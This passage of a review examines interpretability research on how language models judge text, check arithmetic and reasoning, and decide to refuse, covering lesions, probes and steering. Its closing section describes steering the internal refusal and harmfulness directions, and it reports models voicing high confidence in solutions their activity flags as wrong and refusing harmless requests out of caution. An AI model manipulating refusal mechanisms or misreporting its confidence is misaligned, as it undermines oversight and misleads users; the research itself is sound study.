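S is the sender's output, and the gradient ∇R is how steeply the expected rating changes with the receiver's input. If S were a single number, 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient were 0.3, the estimate would be 0.45 rating points. The factor m is 1 when the clean text gets the higher rating and −1 when it gets the lower one. Without m, scores from the two kinds of pair would cancel out. A similar formula covers the connections through which attention moves information between positions. Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task, and this method scores them all at once for each pair instead of testing each in a separate run.

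The highest-scoring connections form the circuit for a task. The researchers checked each circuit with the same faithfulness ratio as Hanna and colleagues, using the expected rating as the score. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all the difference between the two prompts, while restoring random connections recovered almost none. Gemma 3 12B was the main exception, with almost no recovery on chatbot responses and reviews.

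They then traced a second circuit for each task, using the same texts but asking for a category, such as "Yes" or "No", instead of a number. They named the components shared by the rating circuit and this classification circuit the Latent Evaluator, and those in only one circuit the Task Formatters. On this account, the Latent Evaluator computes the judgement and the Task Formatters convert it into the requested format. They ablated only the components shared by the Latent Evaluators for grammar, entailment and similarity.

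The components in this set depend partly on the search method. The researchers repeated the search on ten entailment pairs with ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time. The overlap between the two methods' circuits was only 2 or 3 per cent for connections. For components, it was 16 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B and 31 per cent on Gemma 3 12B. The overlap is above chance, but with a different method the researchers could well have removed different components.

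### What the models still knew

The researchers set the output of every component in the shared Latent Evaluator to zero and tested the models' knowledge. The table shows accuracy before and after this change on two tests. One has multiple-choice questions about clinical medicine, where guessing scores 25%. The other tests recall without options by having the model complete sentences such as "The capital of X is". As a control, the researchers removed the same numbers of attention heads and MLPs, chosen at random from outside the Latent Evaluator. They repeated this with three random draws, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the resulting accuracy.

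| Model | Removed | Clinical questions | Random control | Recall | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 → 48 | 20.3 ± 4.5 | 44.7 → 4.7 | 3.4 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 MLPs | 76 → 47 | 22.3 ± 3.1 | 62.7 → 5.7 | 11.5 ± 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 → 18 | 55.7 ± 7.8 | 60.3 → 49.7 | 62.9 ± 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 MLPs | 88 → 85 | 63.0 ± 31.2 | 62.3 → 54.0 | 53.9 ± 16.9 |
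| Gemma 3 27B | 3 MLPs | 79 → 82 | 80.0 ± 2.9 | 59.3 → 46.3 | 62.3 ± 3.6 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the Latent Evaluator is separate from knowledge in every model except Gemma 3 12B. They count a model's judgement and knowledge as entangled only if removing the Latent Evaluator does more harm than removing random components. By this rule, a model can lose almost everything it knows and its evaluator still counts as separate. Qwen2.5 7B comes close to this. Without its Latent Evaluator, it lost 30 of its 53 points above guessing on clinical questions, all of its advantage over guessing in abstract algebra, and nine-tenths of its recall. Removing random components had reduced it to guessing on the clinical questions, so its higher score there without the Latent Evaluator is little evidence that judgement and knowledge are separate.

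Qwen2.5 7B kept one ability that the random removals destroyed. Its accuracy at judging whether claims were true or false was 81.5 per cent before the lesion and 84.0 per cent after it, compared with 48.0 per cent for the control. This is evidence that the damage was specific, but it doesn't fit the description of the removed components as an evaluator, because judging whether a claim is true is a kind of evaluation. The model could hardly recall facts after the lesion, but this doesn't prove that the lesion hit a store of facts. The claims may have concerned better-known facts than the recall test did, and recognising a fact is often easier than producing it. Llama 3.1 8B didn't keep its accuracy on the same claims, which fell from 78.5 to 47.5 per cent.

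The larger models kept far more of their knowledge, but they had also lost only two or three MLPs. For Qwen2.5 14B, the control on clinical questions has a standard deviation of 31 points over three draws. Two draws that left the score at 85 and one that cut it to 19 would give about the reported mean and spread. One very harmful draw may therefore have pulled down the control's average, and removing the Latent Evaluator may have done no less harm than a typical random removal. The controls also did not match the lesion in depth, since the Latent Evaluator lies mostly in the middle and late layers and a random draw could include early MLPs.

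The lesion lowered Gemma 3 27B's recall by 13 points, while random removals did not lower it at all. The model looks like the clearest case of separation only on clinical questions, where neither the lesion nor the controls had much effect. Gemma 3 12B lost a similar amount of recall, and the researchers acknowledge that evaluation and recall are entangled in both models. They argue that recall does not pass through the Latent Evaluators of the Qwen and Llama models, because the lesion lowered it no more than the controls did. This is hard to accept for the two smallest models, whose recall fell to about 5 per cent.

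Removing only the three attention heads from Gemma 3 12B cut its score on clinical questions from 79 to 63, and its scores in algebra and physics by 18 and 14 points. Removing three random heads changed almost nothing. Recall stayed at 60 per cent, so the model still had the facts but was worse at choosing between four answers. It could still judge claims as true or false almost as well as before, which suggests that it had not lost its ability to evaluate. The three heads mostly carry information from the end of the question to the position where the model answers, so they may just help it select an option.

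### What happened to judgement

Feldhus and colleagues say that judgement collapses when they set the components of the Latent Evaluator to zero, but their evidence comes from a different intervention, reported in their appendix. They went through the connections in order of importance and replaced the activity in each with activity from the corrupted prompt. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to a certain number of connections and then collapsed. On entailment ratings, corrupting the single most important connection was often enough to cause the collapse. Yes-or-no verdicts held up under more corruption than ratings did.

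This shows that the ratings depend on these connections. However, the corrupted prompt contains a text that deserves the opposite rating, so each replacement gives the model information about the wrong text, and even a model that judged this information perfectly would give the wrong rating. Setting a component to zero may have a different effect, because it removes information without supplying any from another text. In Gemma 3 27B, zeroing three MLPs left multiple-choice knowledge intact and reduced recall, but there is no matching figure for how well the model could still rate text. Without that figure, the experiment has not established even a single dissociation between rating and knowledge.

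The researchers also did not run the reverse test, removing the components for recalling facts and measuring judgement. They did trace circuits for two tests of factual knowledge in two models and compare them with the Latent Evaluator. In Gemma 3 12B, the circuit for judging claims used between 78 and 92 per cent of the Latent Evaluator's components, depending on the number of examples. In Qwen2.5 7B, which they class as modular, it used between 49 and 64 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The circuit for questions that require some reasoning used even more in Qwen2.5 7B, between 82 and 90 per cent. Without the reverse test, the study does not establish a double dissociation, and the overlap makes it doubtful that either circuit could be removed whole without harming the other ability.

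The choice of tasks limits the result further. A model needs hardly any knowledge of the world to detect that "The boy are jumping" is ungrammatical, or that "The boy is asleep" contradicts "The boy is jumping into a lake". Even if the lesion had destroyed the ability to make these judgements about grammar and meaning and spared all factual knowledge, it would not have shown that a model can lose the ability to mark the student's answer about Australia while still knowing that the capital is Canberra.

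In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) give another reason to doubt that the components that rate quality are specialised. They studied Themis and Prometheus, two models trained specifically to judge text. They inserted errors, such as a wrong preposition or a swapped name, into summaries of news articles and traced how each error lowered the rating. MLPs in the first few layers responded to the altered word. Attention in the middle layers carried the information to the final position, where later MLPs turned it into a rating. In Themis, the rating became readable at layer 26 of 32.

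They then ran the same analysis on Llama 3 8B, the general model from which Themis was made. Llama moved the information along much the same route and formed its rating at layer 28. Training Themis to judge had therefore adjusted an existing process instead of creating a new one. The experiment did not measure what else that process is used for. The task also required few stored facts, because a model can detect a swapped name by comparing the summary with the article.

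### Features for ungrammatical sentences

Grammar is the simplest of these judgements, so a dedicated component for detecting errors ought to be easiest to find there. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for such a component in six models with up to nine billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For example, one feature might be active when a text mentions a particular bridge.

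Hardy and Padó compared pairs of sentences covering 13 areas of grammar. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, which makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. They selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, switched them off, and measured the probability the model then assigned to each sentence. If the features detect errors, switching them off should make the ungrammatical sentences more probable and leave the grammatical ones unchanged. As a control, they also switched off random sets of features.

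The ungrammatical sentences often did become more probable, but the effect was rarely specific to them. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, the average log-probability of ungrammatical sentences rose by 0.26 and that of grammatical sentences by 0.23, while removing random features barely changed either. Only one area of grammar, in GPT-2, passed all three tests with statistical significance. The features apparently had more to do with how likely a sentence is in general than with errors.

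Hardy and Padó point out that their method may have missed the right features, or that a detector could be spread over several layers. The models also never had to give a verdict, and assigning a sentence a low probability is not the same as judging it ungrammatical. Still, the study's standard for selectivity is better than a comparison with random damage, because the ability that should survive must stay nearly unchanged. None of the models in the table above would meet that standard on recall, since each lost at least eight points.

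### Moving a judgement between answer formats

The Latent Evaluator is better supported as an explanation of inconsistent ratings than as a faculty separate from knowledge. If it holds a judgement that does not depend on the form of the answer, inserting its activity from a rating should also shift the model's answer to a yes-or-no question. Feldhus and colleagues recorded this activity while a model gave a text a high rating, then inserted it while the same model answered a classification question about a text that deserved a negative verdict. The table gives the percentage of cases, rounded to whole numbers, in which the model switched to the positive answer. An asterisk marks results from 26 cases or fewer.

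| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100* | 92* | 25* | 15 | 0 |
| Entailment | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Similarity | 100 | 5 | – | 50 | 97 |
| Reviews | 66 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chatbot responses | 100 | 41 | 22* | 8* | 5* |

The transfer worked almost perfectly in Qwen2.5 7B. On the similarity task, the average probability of the positive answer rose from 1.6 to 85.6 per cent, and the model answered in words rather than with the number 5. But in 16 of the 24 combinations, fewer than half of the answers changed. The researchers attribute these failures to the Task Formatters. For example, entailment questions have three possible answers, and in Gemma 3 27B the late components spread their support across all three, so a positive signal may not be enough to make the model choose one. The researchers acknowledge that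 a failed transfer could also mean that the judgement depends on the answer format. The shared evaluator hypothesis is difficult to refute with this experiment if successes count as evidence for it and failures are attributed to the formatters.

Some of the transferred activity comes from MLPs that process the words of the text. So even when the transfer succeeded, the model may have received information about the good text and evaluated it anew, rather than receiving a finished evaluation.

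Steering gives better evidence for a shared signal, because it can apply a direction from one task to another. The researchers averaged the differences in activity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and added twice this average to the Latent Evaluator while Qwen2.5 7B rated entailment. The model's average expected rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94. A direction computed from unrelated sentences is unlikely to contain information about whether a particular hypothesis follows from its premise. In Gemma 3 12B, directions from other tasks also raised ratings, though by less, while random directions of the same size lowered them in all 20 runs.

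The direction could still represent something simpler than approval, such as a tendency to write a high number. This would explain why steering failed between formats. A direction taken from yes-or-no questions about similarity lowered Qwen2.5 7B's similarity ratings from 2.86 to 2.08 and left those of Gemma 3 27B unchanged. Inserting the whole pattern of activity from a positive yes-or-no answer into a rating prompt did slightly better. It raised the expected rating in most cases for 17 of 24 combinations, but changed the printed rating to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7 per cent of cases in all but two. The near-perfect transfer in Qwen2.5 7B counts against the simpler explanation for that model, but the question is open for the others.

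Some inconsistency between formats can arise without a special mechanism. A judge with an expected rating of 3.6 has to output a whole number, and a slight shift in probability can change its answer from 3 to 4. A perfectly consistent judge is also not necessarily a good one. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) from validity (whether they measure the intended thing). As an example, they compare prompts that researchers have used to make LLM judges rate the fluency of the same set of summaries. One prompt defined fluency by grammar, spelling and word choice, another called its lowest score "disfluency", and a third gave no definition. Repairing a model's Task Formatters might make its ratings agree across formats, but it could not determine what the ratings should measure.

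### Reading a better rating from inside the model

If a model's judgement gets distorted on its way to the output, we should be able to read a better rating from its internal activity. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges rate the same responses ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the better of two responses higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs and gave both the same rating in 42.5 per cent.

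They compared these printed ratings with the expected rating, the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good, and a probe trained on the model's internal activity. Across ten benchmarks, Phi-4's accuracy at picking the better of two responses rose from 0.74 with printed ratings on a ten-point scale to 0.80 with the expected rating. For Qwen3 14B, the expected rating lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.64, but a probe raised it to 0.78, which suggests that the model's activity contained information that its output probabilities obscured. The probes did worse than the printed ratings at matching ratings given by people or GPT-4.

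Feldhus and colleagues tried something similar with a single direction inside the Latent Evaluator. They found this direction without using human ratings, and it tracked those ratings fairly well, but the expected rating did better in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. So for most purposes, the output probabilities already contain the information this direction provides.

Larger gaps appear when a judge applies a criterion badly. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* by Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On fluency, Gemma's printed ratings scored −0.42 on a kappa-like measure of agreement with experts, which is worse than chance. A probe that used 42 features of the same model's activity scored 0.56. Probes beat the printed ratings in seven of eight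 comparisons. The instructions may have contributed to the poor fluency ratings, because they told the judge to look for formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case.

Haldar and colleagues did not switch off any features, so they cannot tell whether the judges used this information. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) intervened on their judges' activity in *Opening LLM Judges*, but they point out that even a changed verdict does not prove that the judge used the information to reach its original verdict.

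Their main test was a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse. The 50 judges agreed with people 45.6 per cent of the time, while probes on the same judges' activity reached 84.6 per cent. Much of this gain came from superficial cues, since preferring the shorter answer scores about 80 per cent on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels. The advantage disappeared on two tasks in which judges rated one answer at a time, the format Feldhus and colleagues also used.

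These results make it harder to conclude that a lesion has destroyed a model's judgement. A model that gives a bad rating may still contain the information needed for a good one, so a lesion that ruins its ratings might only stop that information from reaching the output. Training a probe on the damaged model would help to show whether the information is still there.

Specific biases have proved easier to remove than judgement as a whole. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) treats bias as an internal mapping from surface cues to scores that researchers can manipulate directly. When Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the attention heads most responsible for favouring answers by position, the bias fell by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent when they switched off random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51 per cent on others. Removing a direction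 for length eliminated the judge models' preference for longer answers but did not make them agree with people more often.

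## Circuits that check an answer and circuits that compute it

Feldhus and colleagues found their Latent Evaluator using tasks that required hardly any stored knowledge. Checking a sum requires some, because a model can't tell whether "5 + 8 = 16" is right unless it can produce the correct total itself. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced how four small models compute such sums and how they check them.

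Each prompt contained a short word problem and a worked solution, and the model had to complete the sentence "The above reasoning is" with a verdict such as "valid" or "invalid". In one problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. Some solutions contained a wrong sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"), while others had the right sum but a wrong final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). The researchers wrote eight templates and, for each type of error, generated 6,000 pairs of prompts per template. One prompt in each pair contained the error. A model scored on a pair only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted the right one, so a model that accepted every solution would score zero.

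They also tested solutions that repeat the wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model marked correctly.

| Model | Error in the sum | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

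All four models could complete the sums with perfect accuracy. Yet the version of Qwen trained for mathematics was almost perfect on single errors but nearly always failed when the same error appeared twice. Its high score on single errors evidently didn't come from checking the arithmetic.

### Comparing two written numbers

To find which connections produced the verdicts, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated the importance of each one much as Feldhus and colleagues did, using only pairs that the model had marked correctly. For each template, between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1 per cent of the total, reproduced the model's verdicts almost exactly. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, 53 connections appeared in all eight circuits for errors in the final answer, and 49 of them also belonged to the circuit for errors in the sum, so the model detects both errors in largely the same way.

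Most of these connections are in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. They include attention heads that respond when two written numbers match, which the researchers call consistency heads. Qwen reads 13 as two tokens, "1" and "3". If the solution gives 13 in one place and 16 in the other, a head in layer 12 links the two 1s but not the 3 and the 6. If both numbers are 16, the wrong count of Jane's apples, the head links both pairs of digits, just as it does when both are 13, the correct count.

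The researchers then ran Qwen2.5 1.5B on repeated errors and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with amplified patterns from prompts where only the sum was wrong. Accuracy rose sharply compared with a control that used six random heads. This shows that the heads strongly influence the verdict, but not that the model had detected the wrong sum, because the inserted patterns came from a solution whose two numbers disagreed.

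### A sum that arrives too late

A second set of circuits showed where the models do the addition. The researchers cut the prompts off after "5 + 8 =" and compared them with prompts containing other numbers, such as "3 + 9 =". The connections that mattered were mostly in the higher layers. Those were also the only layers from which a probe could reliably read the correct total.

The order matters because information in a transformer only moves upwards through the layers. An attention head in layer 12 can use what the layers below it computed at earlier positions in the text, but not what layer 22 computed there. The model therefore finishes comparing the two written numbers before it fully computes the sum.

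Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the information to an earlier layer. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, they added the activity from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the model has processed "5 + 8 = 1" and should be about to predict "3", so the added activity probably contains the correct digit, 3, where the solution has a 6. They report that accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81 per cent and that the repair effectively closes the gap, so they presumably mean percentage points, which would take accuracy from 12 to about 93 per cent. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall much. Similar repairs produced large gains in Qwen2.5 Math and Phi-3 but only a modest one in Llama, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of their method.

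So the model has the knowledge, but the check doesn't use it. This separation differs from a dissociation because nothing has been damaged. It is also weak evidence for a separate faculty of judgement, because the check does badly without the sum and much better with it. The researchers did not test for a double dissociation by disabling each circuit. Disabling the higher layers would be a poor test, since MLPs there also help turn the result of the comparison into the word "valid" or "invalid".

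Timing may not be the whole explanation. In Phi-3, which caught the most repeated errors, the probe could partly read the sum from the middle layers. But the probe also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 Math, which caught the fewest. A head that compares two written numbers may not use the true sum even when it is available. The experiment covered only single-digit additions in models with fewer than four billion parameters, and the method for finding circuits is approximate and can miss components.

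Harder sums provide similar evidence about timing. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers, using sums selected so that the model got half of them wrong. Probes on the last layers could still read the first digit of the true total more than 90 per cent of the time. At layer 5, probes could read the numbers to be added, but the total became readable only much later, which suggests that the probes were not doing the addition themselves. The researchers cautiously conclude that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model sometimes fails to turn into the right output.

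### Does written reasoning close the gap?

Writing out a calculation could have the same effect as the repair. Once a model has written "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 is part of the text, and the lowest layers can process it like any other word. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked for an immediate verdict, but a model that first wrote out the sum could compare its own 13 with the 16 in the solution.

Older models had trouble starting such a check. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) separated finding a mistake from fixing it, and reported that models struggled with the first but did well at the second once they knew where the mistake was. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that it also matters who appears to have made the mistake. The benchmark places the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own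 reply. Tsui then calculates a blind spot,

B = 1 − P_own / P_user,

where P_own and P_user are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 20 per cent of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 0.75.

Fourteen models without reasoning training often failed to correct errors in their own replies, with an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent. They corrected the same errors when a user made them, so they had the necessary knowledge and could recognise the mistakes. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5 per cent of errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3 per cent, and turning the reasoning mode on instead raised it to 89.4 per cent. Other models trained to reason also had little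 or no blind spot.

Tsui also found a direction that distinguishes errors in the model's reply from errors in the user's message. Steering two models along it to make their own errors look more like the user's led them to correct more of these errors. Steering along random directions mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the models along the direction Tsui found, so a check can apparently start in at least two ways.

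These errors were planted, however. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest.

Reasoning models also seldom correct their own wrong answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, analysed 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The models usually reconsidered their first answer. More than 90 per cent of these reconsiderations left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. A good check should confirm a right answer, so the first figure alone does not show that the checks failed. The effect on accuracy is more informative. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the total but raised accuracy by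 only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Accuracy had room to rise further on the harder problem sets, where the models typically got 20 to 70 per cent of the problems wrong.

Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on worked solutions that included either a little or a lot of reconsideration of the answer. The models trained on more reconsideration scored about 4 points higher, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from corrections. Written reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by making the first answer right, and less by correcting mistakes that the model judges to be correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own work and more useful for checking work by other families of models.

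Some errors, such as omissions, also leave nothing to compare. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether six models that process both images and text, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find flaws in chains of reasoning. Omissions were the hardest flaw for all of them. A contradiction provides two statements to compare, but noticing an omission requires knowing what should have been there. One would expect this result from a check that works by comparison, although the study didn't look inside the models.

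### Switching off self-verification

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied the internals of a model that checks its work in writing. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 3B on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tried one combination after another, marked each failure "(not 28)", and eventually wrote "40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 (this works)".

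Lee and colleagues identified 33 of the model's 576 attention heads that gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model had reached that number. They switched these heads off each time the model was about to write a verdict. On 300 problems that the intact model had solved, the model then rejected the right solution almost every time and kept searching. Switching off just three of the heads, all in layer 17, was nearly as effective. As controls, they used five random draws of the same number of heads. Other ways of choosing the heads gave larger sets that also stopped the model recognising solutions, so they describe the three as a critical part of the mechanism rather than the whole circuit.

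These heads carry the target number to where the model checks whether it has succeeded. Switching them off deprives the check of that number, so it doesn't show that the model has lost an ability to judge. It also doesn't show that the model can calculate without the heads, because they were working normally while it did the arithmetic. Evidence for a dissociation would require keeping them off throughout and measuring how many sums the model still got right.

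The effect was weaker in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. With 351 of its 1,920 heads switched off at each verdict, it usually rejected the right solution at first but then corrected itself, as in "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works". Lee and colleagues take this as a hint of a larger circuit. But the heads may have been back on by the time the model wrote "Wait". If so, the recovery shows only that written reasoning gives a model another chance to check.

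Lee and colleagues point out that most problems don't come with the answer in the prompt, and that checking an answer against general knowledge may use different components.

### Signs of error that the model does not report

Without a target number, a model might still detect an error without reporting it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a written solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong solution than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. On new problems, the probes scored between 0.72 and 0.96 across five models. Yet when models rated their confidence out of 5, the average was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

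Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models detect their errors but express confidence in them anyway. They tried four ways of using this error signal to improve the answers, and none worked well. Steering against the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Asking the model to try again lowered it by 3 points, and blending in activity from a correct solution reduced one model's accuracy to zero. When they used the probe to pick the best of twelve solutions, Qwen2.5 3B got 62 per cent of problems right, compared with 75 per cent when they took the most common answer.

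The last result suggests that much of the signal may reflect how hard the problem is. That would let the probe predict failure from the first step but wouldn't help it choose between solutions to the same problem. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the signal in Qwen2.5 3B. On 18 problems that the model got right only some of the time, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. But the one reasoning model in the study showed no such difference on its 14 problems, so there is little evidence that it was aware of particular mistakes.

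Despite the failed repairs, signs of error can still be useful for correcting a model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) traced which internal features contributed to each step of reasoning and trained a classifier to recognise the patterns that accompany errors. It then corrected faulty reasoning by changing individual features. The patterns differed greatly between kinds of task, which counts against a single error detector for all of them.

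### A falsehood that goes unchallenged

A model can also fail to use a fact it doesn't need to work out. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, by presenting a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, Minerva got between one and four facts wrong, depending on the wording. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted, as in a question about how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, Minerva went along with 18 of the falsehoods. Davide and Collovà describe the questions as identical across the five versions, but this example asks about something other than the disputed fact. The difference may therefore come from what the question asked as well as from how the prompt presented the falsehood.

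The researchers checked whether Minerva still had the right answer by translating activity inside the network into the words it makes more likely. For 25 of the 29 wrong answers across all five versions, the true word was among the top ten candidates in the later layers. The researchers then removed the direction for the false word from those layers and had Minerva answer again. Two people judged the new answers without knowing which direction the researchers had removed.

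| Direction removed | Corrected | Partly corrected | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Removing the direction for the true word changed 12 of the 25 answers but corrected none, so the corrections did not come from disturbance alone. But the sample is small, and 18 of the 25 cases came from prompts that presupposed the falsehood.

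Davide and Collovà also trained a probe to tell true premises from false ones. It was 77 per cent accurate at layer 10, but removing its direction corrected none of the 25 answers. They conclude that what the probe detects does not sustain the falsehood. However, they removed the direction only in layers 19 to 29, where a probe's accuracy was about 61 per cent, so they may have intervened too late to affect what the probe had detected.

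They describe Minerva as actively suppressing the truth. A simpler explanation is that it had the fact but never compared it with the premise, because the question was about something else. With the false word removed, the true one could become the strongest candidate. As in the validation gap, the model has the knowledge but the check doesn't use it. The cause must be different, though, because the true word typically entered the top ten about a sixth of the way through the network, so it didn't arrive too late.

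In a separate test of 124 pairs of risky and harmless requests, Minerva complied with both requests in 59 pairs and refused both out of caution in 20. Internally, it leaned more towards caution on the risky requests, but the difference was statistically reliable in only two of twelve risk categories. The researchers didn't intervene on this difference, so they could not tell whether it influences what Minerva refuses.

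## Steering experiments on judging harm and refusing

Davide and Collovà measured a slight internal lean towards caution in Minerva but did not test whether it influenced what the model refused. Steering can test this. Earlier work had traced refusal in many chat models to a single direction, and researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether the model refuses it.

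### Two positions in the prompt

Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. When Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out, models refused considerably fewer harmful requests. This suggested that a model often decides whether to refuse while it processes these tokens. The researchers therefore recorded the model's activity at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt.

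At each position, they averaged the model's activity separately for harmful requests it had refused and harmless requests it had accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activity for requests the model had handled wrongly. At the end of the request, harmful requests it had accepted were closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests it had refused were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and these requests were closer to the average for those the model had treated the same way.

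The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request,

v_harm = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

and the refusal direction is the corresponding difference at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two is only about 0.1, as Zhao and colleagues report. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request.

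The grouping alone is weak evidence for two separate signals. Zhao and colleagues point out that activity at the end of the prompt could also represent harm, if the model had misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. The grouping at the end of the request could partly reflect vocabulary. Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions at 39 stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. On ordinary test prompts, the directions separated harmful from harmless requests very well even before training, because words that appear mostly in harmful requests are enough to tell the two apart. When the harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with only the harmful content replaced, the untrained network scored near chance and later versions did better. A trained model therefore seems to detect more than vocabulary, but a high score on ordinary test prompts isn't enough to show this.

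### The reply inversion task

Since both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals can't show which one represents harm. Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion" prompt that describes what a user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model therefore has to use an agreeable word to call a request harmful. The table shows their two examples.

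| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the verdict on the cake. The same direction makes the model refuse in ordinary conversation, so it doesn't simply favour words of refusal. Adding the refusal direction usually left the verdict on harmless requests at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction makes the model refuse without changing its judgement of harm.

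The second row makes this conclusion less certain. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer about the bomb to "No", which in this task means that the request is harmless. The researchers attribute this to the direction triggering words that mean refusal, whatever the question. If so, steering would also push the model towards "No" on the cake, so the unchanged answer there can't show that the model's judgement stayed the same. It does show that the refusal direction isn't a second harmfulness direction, which should have changed the answer to "Certainly".

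A commenter on the researchers' forum post, jamies, asked what "refusal" meant here. In the ordinary steering tests, a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry", but in this task the refusal rate seemed to be the share of "No" answers. A model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it, so jamies argued that the refusal direction had failed to cause a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusing.

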